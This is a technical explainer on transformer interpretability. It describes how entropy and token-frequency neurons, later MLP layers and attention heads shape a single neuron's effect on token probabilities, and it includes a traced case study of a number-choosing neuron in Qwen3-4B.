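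A write in the null space of the unembedding leaves every numerator u_t · h unchanged. If it doubles the length of the stream, it halves every logit. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same write therefore makes "tea" less likely if it is the leading token, but doubles its probability if it is in second place. A list of promoted tokens couldn't describe this neuron, because it can raise or lower the probability of any token but can't change the order of the tokens.

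Whether the write lengthens the stream depends on what is already there:

‖h + av‖² = ‖h‖² + 2a(v · h) + a²‖v‖²

Suppose v has length 1 and the stream's component along it is −3. An activation of 2 brings the component to −1, which shortens the stream and makes the prediction more confident. An activation of 8 brings it to +5, which lengthens the stream and makes the prediction less confident. So even an entropy neuron may not raise entropy in every context.

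Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation. They replaced the neuron's activation with its mean and recorded the size of the change in the model's loss (minus the log-probability of the correct token), then repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly, which suggests that a fixed divisor is usually a good approximation for single neurons. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

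The pattern appeared in all seven models tested. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalisation, compared with 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These shares are based on absolute changes in loss, so they don't show whether the two routes pushed a prediction in the same direction. One possible reason for the variation between models is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

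Stolfo and colleagues examined one of these neurons, number 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, by capping its activation at its mean. The results suggest that the neuron normally acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss.

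Such a hedge is likely to be useful in repeated text, because the model can become very confident that the repetition will continue. Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token passages. During the second copy, the model's entropy and loss fell sharply, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Limiting neuron 2378 to its average activation from the first copy reduced entropy by up to a further 70%, while ablating two other entropy neurons slightly increased it. In naturally occurring text with repeated six-token sequences, the reduction for neuron 2378 was at most 20%, so the neuron is usually less important than it is in the artificial passages.

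Neuron 2378's response depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the same token will follow it again. Stolfo and colleagues disabled one such head in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token of the sequence, and the neuron's mean activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, and less to which token comes next. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up this link by studying entropy neurons when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

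The entropy neurons of GPT-2 are inactive in Baroni and colleagues' models without LayerNorm, as one would expect if they work by changing the divisor. These models still predict text nearly as well as the originals, so this form of confidence control can't matter much on average. But it may matter in rare cases. The largest of these models was extremely overconfident on a few sequences, enough to raise its average loss on one dataset from about 2.4 to 130. Those sequences contained tokens missing from the fine-tuning text, so the inactive entropy neurons may not be the cause.

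### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found last-layer neurons, which they call token-frequency neurons, that change logits according to how common each token is. Such a neuron might raise the logits of "the" and the comma and lower those of rare words, or do the opposite. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to resemble the token frequencies in its training text, so these neurons can also affect its confidence.

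To find neurons that affect the loss through token frequency, Stolfo and colleagues treated the list of every token's log-frequency, minus the average, as a direction in logit space. They ablated each last-layer neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, then repeated the ablation while keeping the logits' component along this direction unchanged. For some neurons, keeping it unchanged removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model.

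The best-studied example is neuron 417 in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter model. A higher activation moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron's output direction suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, predicts common tokens too often, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to those frequencies.

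Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, seem at first to contradict this. In the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, they found a single direction in the final, normalised stream that approximately reproduces the token frequencies when multiplied by the unembedding and passed through softmax. The component of the final state along this direction, which they call λ, measures how strongly frequency affects the prediction. When they increased λ in Llama-3.2-3B, predictions moved steadily towards the token frequencies. They argue that token-frequency neurons work by writing along this direction, and that a neuron that reduces λ moves predictions away from the frequencies.

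Both results are consistent with the softmax formula. A write can change each token's logit in proportion to its log-frequency. Such a write moves the prediction towards the corpus frequencies if the tokens the model currently favours are rarer, on average, than the tokens in the corpus, and further away if the favoured tokens are more common. A single token gains probability if its log-frequency is above the average for the current prediction, and loses probability if it is below. For example, a moderately common word like "tea" becomes more likely when the other likely tokens are rare names, and less likely when they are "the" and the comma.

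The starting value of λ also varies with context. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, Liu and colleagues found that it was high at the beginning and fell as the text became more informative. When they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. When they shuffled the tokens, it stayed high throughout. In Llama-3.1-70B, it became slightly negative late in the passages, so this component suppressed common tokens.

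An entropy neuron could reduce λ without writing along the frequency direction. The normalised state has a nearly fixed length, so a large write into the null space shrinks every other component, including λ. Liu and colleagues' claim that a neuron affects λ only to the extent that it writes along the frequency direction is therefore too strong.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) sorts a related group of neurons in Pythia models into those that boost rare tokens and those that suppress them. A neuron with one of these labels can still affect the prediction as a whole differently in different contexts. On ordinary text, neuron 417 increases entropy when the model's top prediction is correct. On Stolfo and colleagues' duplicated passages, limiting its activation increased entropy, so the neuron had been reducing it there. A possible explanation is that the top prediction in ordinary text is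 often a common token, so suppressing common tokens makes the prediction less certain. In a repeated passage, the top prediction may instead be a rarer word copied from the first occurrence, and suppressing common tokens then makes the prediction more certain.

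## How later layers carry, redirect or reverse a write

Later layers can respond differently to the same write in different contexts, and this can change the sign of its total effect.

### The derivative of the later layers

Suppose an experimenter adds a small dose to a neuron's activation. The stream just after the neuron's layer changes by dose × v. To get the approximate change in the final stream, we multiply this by the Jacobian J, a matrix of the derivatives of the final stream with respect to the stream at the neuron's layer. For token t, ignoring the final normalisation:

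total effect on the logit of t ≈ dose × u_t · (Jv)

If the later layers didn't respond, J would be the identity matrix I, and the formula would give the direct effect, dose × (u_t · v). The output direction v is fixed, so for a given small dose, any difference in effect between contexts must come from J.

Each later layer adds its output to the stream, so its own derivative is the identity plus a matrix R that describes its response. With two later layers:

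J = (I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁

The first term is the direct effect. The next two are each layer's response to the write itself, and the last is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Each extra layer doubles the number of terms, so twenty later layers give about a million terms.

Within an MLP layer, the response depends on fixed weights and on the slopes of the activation functions, as *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) shows for a simple network. Take a later ungated neuron with input weights w and output direction v′. Ignoring normalisation and any layers after it, each unit of dose changes the logit of t through this neuron by:

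(w · v) × slope × (v′ · u_t)

The slope is the rate at which the later neuron's activation rises with its input, and it is the only factor that depends on context. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the neuron either passes on the write with a fixed sign or blocks it. The total effect across later neurons can still change sign between contexts, because different neurons are on. With GELU, the slope can also be slightly negative, down to about −0.13.

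A single later gated neuron can pass on the same write with opposite signs in two contexts. If the write changes the neuron's gate input, its activation changes at a rate equal to the slope of Swish times the linear input, which can be positive or negative. At a gate input of 2, the slope is about 1.09, so the activation changes by about +1.64 per unit of gate input if the linear input is +1.5, and by about −1.64 if it is −1.5.

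The matrix can be used without building all of it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses automatic differentiation to calculate how a small movement along a chosen direction changes the logits, then applies the derivative of softmax to get the change in probabilities. Attention layers can also carry a write to later token positions, and the paper measures effects there while holding the intervening tokens fixed.

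### A later neuron that is on in one context and off in another

Suppose neuron A has the output direction (1, 0) and an activation of 1 in two contexts. The unembedding vector of "tea" is also (1, 0). The second coordinate of the residual stream carries information about the context and is 2 in the first and −3 in the second. Neuron B, in a later layer, has the output direction (−2, 0). Its activation is the sum of the stream's two coordinates if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The last two columns show what happens when we add 0.1 to A's activation.

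| Context | Stream after A | Activation of B | Logit of "tea" | Logit with dose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 3 | −5 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Second | (1, −3) | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |

The direct effect of the dose is +0.1 in both contexts. In the first, the dose also raises B's activation by 0.1, which makes B subtract another 0.2 from the logit. In the second, B is off and stays off.

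B's output direction determines what happens to the write in the first context. If the direction were (2, 0), B would relay the write, and the logit of "tea" would rise by 0.3. If the direction were (0, 2) and the unembedding of "coffee" were (0, 1), B would redirect the write. The logit of "tea" would still rise by 0.1, but the logit of "coffee" would rise by 0.2, so "tea" would become less likely relative to "coffee".

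The Jacobian describes only the effect of small doses. In the second context, a dose above 2 turns B on. A dose of 3 raises the logit of "tea" by 1, while a dose of 5 lowers it by 1. The derivative at zero dose is positive, so it does not predict this reversal.

Averaging over contexts can also hide such a change. The logit lens, a common method, applies the unembedding to an intermediate state as if no layers were left to run. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) also uses a "Jacobian lens", which first multiplies the state by the average Jacobian to the last layer. This accounts for how later layers typically respond, so it should usually describe a write's total effect better than the logit lens does. But in the example above, the effect on "tea" averages to zero even though it isn't zero in either context.

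### Following a write through the model

In a real model, researchers can find where a write's effect changes by running the same tokens with and without the dose. They record the residual stream after each layer in both runs and subtract the states without the dose from those with it. Just after the neuron's layer, the difference is dose × v. If the difference changes across a later layer, that layer's output differed between the runs by the same amount. If nothing else was changed, the dose caused every difference between the runs. The subtraction doesn't show which differences affect the prediction, or whether a layer responded to the write itself or to another layer's response.

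The size of the difference a write makes at a later layer is a poor guide to its effect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference at a later layer into a part along the earlier difference and a part perpendicular to it. For example, if the difference is (1, 0) at one layer and (0.5, 1) at a later one, the layers in between have halved the original difference and added (0, 1), so its length has grown from 1 to about 1.12. If they had added (0, −1) instead, the length would be the same, but the effect on a token whose logit depends only on the second coordinate would have the opposite sign.

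Hu and colleagues studied how rewording a multiple-choice question can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In Qwen3-32B, they found that changing the direction of the perpendicular part, while keeping its size the same, could change the model's answer.

The next step is to project the difference after each layer onto the tokens of interest. To compare tokens A and B, we take its dot product with u_A − u_B. The projection shows how the difference would change the gap between the two logits if the remaining layers didn't respond to it, ignoring changes in the final normalisation. In the example above, the projection for "tea" in the first context changes from +0.1 after A to −0.1 after B, so the reversal happens at B's layer. This doesn't necessarily identify the cause, since a layer might reverse the projection only because of something an earlier layer wrote that had no effect on either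 token at the time. For the same reason, a write with zero projection can still affect the logits through later layers.

To test whether a later attention or MLP output causes an effect, researchers rerun the model with the dose while clamping that output at its value from the run without the dose. Clamping B in the first context changes the total effect on "tea" from −0.1 to +0.1, so B's response caused the reversal. Clamping shows how much of the effect depends on a component's response in that context and at that dose. It doesn't show that the component responds to the neuron's write directly, because it may be responding to another component's output. The effects of clamping several components separately also may not add up to the effect of clamping them together. Huang and Liu use this kind of clamping in their number-choice experiments.

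Two follow-up tests are useful. The first runs the model without the dose but inserts the component's output from the run with it, which shows whether the change in that output is enough to produce the effect. The second removes the neuron's write from only that component's input, leaving it in the stream for everything else. If the component's output changes, the component reads the write.

Attention at the final position reads states from earlier positions, so later computation there depends on more than that position's residual stream. An experimenter who tracks only the final position can miss an effect that reaches it through another token.

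A derivative can't reliably replace these runs when the change is large. Hu and colleagues tried to predict which rewordings of a question would cause errors by using derivatives halfway through Qwen3-32B. They measured each method by the probability that it ranked a random failure as riskier than a random non-failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The derivative method scored 0.683. The model's lead for the correct answer on the original question scored 0.869, although it doesn't depend on the rewording. Adding the size of the difference the rewording made halfway through the model, and that difference's growth over the remaining layers, raised this to 0.907. Derivatives may do better for neurons, because a reworded question is probably a much larger change than a typical dose to one neuron, but the result is still a good reason to check an estimate against the actual intervention.

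### A German neuron that later neurons depend on

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron whose write affects the output partly by allowing later neurons to act. The neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, is active on German text. A simple classifier using only its activation distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

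Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron by setting its activation to its average on English text. This raised the model's loss on German text from the European Parliament by more than 10%. To measure the direct effect, they repeated the ablation while holding the outputs of all later layers fixed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and set the later layers' outputs to the values from the original ablation. Each of these two interventions raised the loss substantially.

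The direct effect of the neuron's output direction is to raise the logits of common German tokens and leave those of common English ones almost unchanged.

The indirect effect involves n-grams, short sequences of tokens. Quirke and colleagues report that neurons in later layers recognise and complete n-grams common in German, but only when the German neuron is active. They tested this on 189 three-token sequences, placing each after twenty random common German tokens so that only the sequence itself could help predict its last token. In the fully trained model, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences, and nearly all the increase came through later layers.

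The token the German neuron helps promote therefore depends on the tokens just before it. The neuron writes roughly the same signal each time, and the later neurons supply the particular completion. A list of the tokens the German neuron promotes directly would include common German words but could miss most of these completions.

Quirke and colleagues chose sequences for which ablation caused a large increase in loss and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The results therefore show that this route exists, but not how often the model uses it on German text. The split also treats all later layers as one unit. Quirke and colleagues note that the n-gram detectors don't correspond neatly to single neurons, so many later neurons may each carry a small part of the effect.

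The model's training history is further evidence that a neuron's effect depends on later layers. The model learned to predict the German sequences early in training, around the time the German neuron appeared, but for a while ablating the neuron had almost no effect on those predictions. The later layers came to depend on the neuron only gradually, and the predictions improved little during that time. Quirke and colleagues suspect that this dependence keeps the n-gram detectors from responding to unrelated text, but they didn't test this.

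These experiments show that later layers can use the same write to raise the probability of different tokens in different contexts. They don't show the effect on a given token changing sign, which would require later layers to also lower that token's probability in some contexts.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

A neuron can also affect the output by changing where a later attention head attends. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it must attend somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. In many models, heads often put nearly all their attention on the first token of the sequence. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the median head of a GPT-2 Medium replication, the vector the head would add from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token therefore adds very little.

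To find neurons that might control this switch, Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to score each pair of neuron and attention head. A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key from each available position. The score measures how much a write along the neuron's output direction increases the match between the query and the first token's key. If the score is positive, a higher activation should increase attention to the first token and shrink the head's output.

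They tested this for neuron 3594 in layer 4 and the first head in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input at the current position and left it in place for the rest of the model. When the neuron's activation had been positive, removing it reduced attention to the first token and increased the length of the head's output, as the score predicted. Only that head's input was changed, so the result can't be due to other components responding to the neuron.

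This kind of neuron weakens the head's output but doesn't determine which tokens the head promotes, so its effect depends on what the head would otherwise have added. Suppose the head would add 3 to the logit of "tea" if it ignored the first token completely, and the first token adds nothing. A neuron that raises the head's attention to the first token from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the head's contribution from 2.4 to 1.2, which lowers the logit by 1.2. In another context, where the head would subtract 3 if it ignored the first token, the same change in attention raises the logit by 1.2.

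The neuron performs the same operation in both contexts, so this kind of sign change could be very common. But Gurnee and colleagues measured attention and the length of the head's output, not the effect on individual tokens. The neuron's total effect also includes its direct effect and the responses of other heads, which may be larger than its effect through the switched head.

### Adjacent layers that partly reverse each other

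In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that involves whole layers rather than particular neurons or heads. They took the combined attention and MLP output that each layer adds to the residual stream, calculated the cosine similarity between these vectors for every pair of layers, and averaged the results over about 100,000 tokens of varied text.

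In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors. Their average similarity was about −0.2, and sometimes as low as −0.4. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart added vectors that were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned.

Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so even a similarity of −0.2 is notable. To get a realistic baseline, Patrawala and colleagues compared adjacent layers' vectors from different tokens. The similarity averaged about −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is far outside what the layers' usual output directions would produce by chance.

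A negative similarity between two layers' outputs could arise because the later layer responds to the earlier one, or because both respond to something before them. To distinguish these explanations, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of one layer's output the next layer received, from none to twice the normal amount. The more of this output the next layer received, the more strongly its own output opposed it, and the relationship was close to linear. This is good evidence that the next layer responds to what the previous one wrote.

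Removing the previous layer's output sometimes made the next layer's output move in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair after ablation. When the previous layer's output was scaled to much larger multiples of its normal size, the next layer's opposition to it began to weaken. A large increase in a neuron's activation may therefore meet proportionally less opposition than a small one.

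Patrawala and colleagues then used the next layer's response matrix, R from above, to test whether the layer opposes changes in all directions equally. If a small change Δ enters the stream, the layer adds RΔ, so the total becomes Δ + RΔ. They averaged R with its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped), which keeps the part of the response that lies along the original change. The eigenvectors of this averaged matrix are at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue gives the strength and sign of the response along it.

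| Eigenvalue | What the next layer does to a small write along this direction |
|---|---|
| −1 | cancels it |
| −0.5 | halves it |
| 0 | leaves it unchanged |
| +0.5 | increases it by half |

Patrawala and colleagues examined fifty cases in which the next layer opposed the previous one. In each, they made a linear approximation of the next layer and took the fifty eigenvectors along which the previous layer's output had its largest components. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of what it receives and strengthens others. In fifty cases without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around zero. The approximation had an error of about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of the previous layer's output.

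This analysis has two limits. The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of the previous layer's output. The averaged matrix also leaves out part of the response at right angles to the write, so even with an eigenvalue of −1, a write may still leave something behind that favours or disfavours a token.

How much adjacent layers oppose each other depends on the context. For each token in text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted the adjacent pairs of layers with a similarity below −0.1. The average was 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability". In Wikipedia text, the average count rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding context. Their hypothesis, which they didn't test directly, is that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For the last part of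 the number "1,808,202", the candidates might be "hundred", "thousand" and "million". If this is right, whether a neuron's write survives may depend on the context.

The pattern is absent in GPT-2 and the Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout after the attention and MLP parts of each layer may be the reason, but they didn't test this by training models with and without it. Because the pattern is absent in GPT-2, a neuron's direct effect may predict its total effect better there than in a Llama or Qwen model, and much of the detailed work on single neurons uses GPT-2.

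### From a whole layer to one neuron

The next layer can strengthen some neurons' writes even when the average similarity between layers is −0.2. A layer's output is the sum of its attention output and thousands of neuron writes, and the similarity describes only that total. Suppose two neurons write vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, and the next layer cancels the first write and increases the second by half. The similarity between the two layers' outputs is about −0.32, even though the second write is now stronger.

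A later layer can oppose a write without reversing it. If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second removes 20% of what the first wrote. An eigenvalue of −1 cancels the write completely. To reverse the write along its own direction, the next layer's response would have to be larger than the write itself. The effect on a particular token's logit can reverse more easily, because the response can include new directions that also affect that logit.

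One could measure the next layer's effect on a single neuron's write by calculating v · (Rv), with v scaled to length 1. At −1, the layer cancels the write along v, and below −1, it reverses it. For the effect on token t, one could calculate u_t · (v + Rv), which also includes the new directions, although later layers may change the result again. Either calculation would have to cover many contexts, because R varies between them. Patrawala and colleagues pooled their eigenvalues across cases, so their results don't show whether a layer cancels a given direction in one context and strengthens it in another.

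### Cancellation around a feed-forward block

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found another kind of cancellation, and this one does appear in GPT-2. They also studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. For each position, they estimated how much every token contributed to the vector there, then compared the estimates from before and after each MLP layer.

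The MLP layers changed which tokens contributed most, but the steps around them undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector already in the stream was more than twice as long as the MLP output added to it, so the original pattern of contributions still dominated the sum. The next normalisation weakened the MLP's influence further, because MLP outputs tend to have very large values in a few dimensions where the learned weights of the normalisation tend to be small. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest weights, the average change they attributed to the MLP layers fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, on a scale where 0 means no change.

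Adding a short vector to a long one doesn't remove the short one, and GPT-2's normalisation changes only the copy of the stream that the next block reads. The write therefore stays at full strength in the stream itself. Patrawala and colleagues found active opposition, which is a different effect, so the two results for GPT-2 don't conflict.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the contributions of input tokens, not the effect of neurons on output tokens. Still, the mechanism suggests that a neuron may have little influence on the next block if it writes mainly in dimensions that the normalisation shrinks. The normalisation's learned weights are the same in every context, so this shrinking alone can't explain why a neuron's effect changes sign between contexts.

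## One neuron traced through a model that picks a number

In their number-choice experiments, Huang and Liu follow one neuron in Qwen3-4B through most of the steps between its activation and the model's answer. Every number in the requested range is a correct answer, so an intervention can change the model's preference without making the answer wrong.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the probability of each answer when a prompt asks Qwen3-4B for a random integer from 1 to 30. The answer 17 had a probability of 0.919 in the ordinary chat format and 0.980 when the reply began with "Answer: ". Before instruction tuning, the model's most likely answer was 15, at only 0.069, compared with 0.033 for each number under an even spread. These results independently confirm the strong preference for 17, but the paper didn't examine neurons.

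Formatting also affects how strongly the model favors 17. On six questions where the reply began "The number is", Huang and Liu found that 17 received an average of 0.284 of the probability assigned to the thirty candidates. Adding an empty Qwen3-style reasoning block raised this share to 0.854.

Huang and Liu's paper is a November 2026 preprint. It doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed, and nobody seems to have replicated the neuron experiments.

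### How Huang and Liu chose the neuron

Huang and Liu scored neurons in every layer while varying the range in the prompt. They used gradient attribution, which relies on derivatives, and perturbation probing, which requires two model runs per prompt. They combined the best candidates from both methods into a list of twenty and set each one to zero. Among those that met their other criteria, they kept the neuron whose removal most increased 17's share on prompts with the range 1 to 40. This was neuron 8172 in layer 29 of a 36-layer model, with layers numbered from 0.

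A neuron picked for its large effect may have a smaller one on new prompts, so they also tested new wordings of the 1–40 request in three related Qwen checkpoints, each with its own selected neuron. Without the intervention, at most 17% of replies were the number 17. When they held the neuron at zero throughout the reply, between 76% and 92% were. The effect at 1–40 is therefore not an accident of selection. The Qwen3-4B neuron failed one of their checks, because zeroing it also changed an answer at 1–20 from 13 to 5. They later corrected the selection procedure and reran it only on Qwen3-4B, where it gave the same neuron.

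For a more controlled test, they shifted the neuron's activation up or down by a fixed dose of 1.82 on eighteen wordings of the 1–30 request. That dose is a quarter of the typical change in the neuron's activation when the upper limit goes from 30 to 35. To check whether any write of that size would have the same effect, they picked another neuron at random from the same layer and scaled its dose so that its write had the same length. A single control neuron is limited evidence, however.

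Before the test, they predicted that a positive dose to neuron 8172 would favour 17 over 23, and that a positive dose to neuron 2836 in layer 34 would favour 23 over 17. Excluding one prompt with a mislabelled comparison run, 66 of the 68 effects had the predicted sign, and the other two were too small to count.

The slope of the output with respect to the layer-34 neuron's activation was negative in all twelve prompts Huang and Liu checked. The neuron had earlier seemed to change sign between contexts because, when they replaced its activation with the value from a 1–35 prompt, the effects had opposite signs in different groups of wordings and nearly cancelled overall. This was probably because the replacement value was higher than the original in some wordings and lower in others. Changing the activation by the same amount in every prompt removes this difference.

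### Similar direct effects, different total effects

To compare ranges, Huang and Liu set the neuron's activation to the same value in each, then moved it up and down by the same step, usually 5. They recorded the log-probability of each possible first digit from 1 to 9, relative to the average over all nine, and calculated the neuron's response:

response = (values at the lower activation − values at the higher activation) / (2 × step)

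The response is a list of nine numbers, one per digit, each positive if its digit gains as the activation falls. Huang and Liu calculated it in seven ranges, both for the direct effect alone and for the total effect, and compared the ranges using cosine similarity.

The mean cosine similarity for the direct effect was 0.996, 0.993 and 0.998 in the three checkpoints, as expected, because neither the output direction nor the unembedding depends on the prompt. The mean similarity for the total effect was only 0.66, 0.53 and 0.78. A cosine of 0.996 is an angle of about 5 degrees, and a cosine of 0.66 is about 49 degrees. The activation and the step were the same in every range, so most of the variation must come from how later layers processed the neuron's output.

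Clamping the later MLP outputs removed an average of 69%, 60% and 85% of the difference in response between ranges. Huang and Liu didn't repeat this with a control neuron, so the result could hold for any write at that layer. For some of these older experiments, only summary figures remain, so nobody can check how much individual prompts varied.

They also compared ordinary requests with requests to give every number an equal chance, again at a common activation. Clamping the later MLPs reduced the squared difference between the two responses by 95% to 97%. This corresponds to a reduction of about 80% in the difference itself, so the later MLPs account for most of it.

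The neurons that contribute most to the response needn't be the ones that make it vary between contexts. Ten late neurons supplied 42%, 31% and 18% of the response's size in the three checkpoints, but blocking them removed only 8%, 2% and 20% of the difference between contexts. A researcher who traced the largest contributions in one context could therefore miss most of what changes in another.

Later layers can also make the effect much smaller or much larger. For the range 21–40, the direct response had a length of about 0.07 and the full response about 0.02, so the later layers cancelled most of the direct response. A repeat with different prompts and a smaller step gave lengths of 0.058 and 0.019.

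On two versions of the 1–40 request, by contrast, later layers greatly amplified the effect. Zeroing the neuron changed the reply from 23 to 17. Huang and Liu measured each component's contribution to the change in the score difference between a first digit of 2 and a first digit of 1, before the final normalisation. Removing the neuron's own output accounted for just under 7% of the change, and changes in the last four MLP layers accounted for about 87%, in the same direction. Some individual neurons changed a lot. In layer 35, for example, neuron 2165 went from −25.13 to −1.24 and neuron 672 from −7.27 to −21.12. This calculation shows which later neurons responded, but not which of them caused the others to respond.

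### Changing the range reverses an effect

The sign changes most clearly when Huang and Liu zero the neuron and compare 17 with 15. They use the same twelve templates for both ranges.

| Range in the prompt | Prompts where 17 lost ground to 15 | Change in log-odds of 17 over 15 (nat) | Median change (nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 12 of 12 | −2.270 to −0.692 | −1.470 |
| 1–40 | 0 of 12 | +0.860 to +2.033 | +1.462 |

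A split this clean is hard to attribute to noise. But the templates are close variants, such as "Pick a number between 1 and 30" with and without a full stop, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent prompts would be.

Softmax can't produce this reversal, because the comparison uses log-odds. The sign of the natural activation probably isn't responsible either. At 1–30, zeroing and a positive dose had effects of almost the same shape, so the activation was negative and zeroing raised it. To explain the 1–40 results, Huang and Liu suggest that a more negative activation favours first digits of 2 and 3 over 1, so zeroing favours 1. This implies that the activation was negative there too.

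The sets differ in two other ways. Zeroing adds a dose equal to minus the natural activation, so the dose varies with the prompt, and the model had written different text before the number in each range. At 1–30, the shape of the effect was nearly the same whether the dose was 1.82 or the amount needed to reach zero, but the dose could still matter at 1–40. A better test would use a fixed dose and the same preceding text in both ranges. The experiments at a common activation make it likely that later layers contribute to the reversal, but they measured first digits, which can't distinguish 17 from 15.

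The neuron's effects on the numbers 10 to 19 were almost unrelated between the 1–30 and 1–40 ranges, with a median correlation of −0.101. If the effect had only changed sign, the correlation would have been near −1. The change from 17 losing ground to 17 gaining it is therefore one part of a broader rearrangement.

### Whether 17 gains depends on its rival

The sign can also depend on which number 17 is compared with, even with the same prompt and dose. In the introductory example, a dose of 1.82 favoured 17 over 23 but lowered 17's own share. The prompt was "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." The shares of all three numbers show why this happened.

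| Number | Share before dose | Share after dose | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 | −17% |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 | +26% |
| 23 | 0.00000018 | 0.00000010 | −45% |

The log-odds of 17 over 15 fell by 0.420 nat. The dose therefore raised the odds of 17 against a number that had almost no probability, but lowered them against 15, the only likely alternative. This competition effect follows from the softmax formula and requires no change in the neuron's behaviour.

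The dose lowered 17 relative to 15 in all eighteen wordings, by an average of 0.284 nat. A write of the same length from the control neuron raised 17 relative to 15 in all eighteen, by an average of 0.074 nat, so the drop isn't a general reaction to a disturbance of that size. Within the 1–30 range, the sign of the dose's effect on this pair was stable.

The changes in log-probability across all thirty numbers also followed a similar pattern in most wordings. In sixteen of the eighteen, they correlated at 0.96 or higher with the median change in the other wordings. Huang and Liu used that median to estimate the new distribution for each prompt. On the example prompt, the estimate had 89% less error than assuming no change, but it still wrongly kept 17 as the most likely answer.

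That error was possible because the prompt began near a tie. Before the dose, 17 led 15 by 0.390 nat. In the other seventeen prompts, the gap between the two numbers was at least 3.03 nat, and the median gap across all eighteen was 19.775. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one of 199 measured conditions in which an intervention changed the most likely answer. We can therefore infer from it that a small dose can change the answer, but not how often that happens. When they varied the dose on this prompt, the answer changed from 17 to 15 between 87.5% and 100% of the original dose.

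Near ties may also explain some large effects outside this task. Huang and Liu zeroed the neuron on 571 arithmetic problems with a single correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, the probability of the correct answer changed by 0.007 on average, but by as much as 0.62 on one problem. Many of the sensitive problems were equations with two nearly tied answers, and control neurons had comparable effects on them.

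### Two later MLP layers change the effect

Huang and Liu also used the example prompt to follow the write from one token to the next. Qwen3-4B outputs the digits of 17 and 15 as separate tokens. Huang and Liu added the dose only at the position just before the number, and the model still produced 1 as the first digit. At the next position, the log-odds of 7 over 5 were +0.390 without the dose and −0.030 with it.

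The neuron's output isn't in the residual stream at that next position, so it can affect the choice between 7 and 5 only through attention, which reads keys and values (the vectors a head copies) stored at earlier positions. Huang and Liu swapped these keys and values between runs with and without the dose. Those in layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of the dose's effect on that choice. Swapping only the values gave about 54%, and only the keys about 14%.

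They then looked at which attention heads used the changed values. In the run with the dose, they replaced the output of head 26 in layer 33 with its output when the values in layers 32 and 33 came from the run without the dose. This raised the log-odds of 7 over 5 by 0.153 nat. Doing the same for the layer's other 31 heads together raised them by only 0.034 nat. Either replacement was enough to restore the answer 17, so head 26 isn't the only route for the effect.

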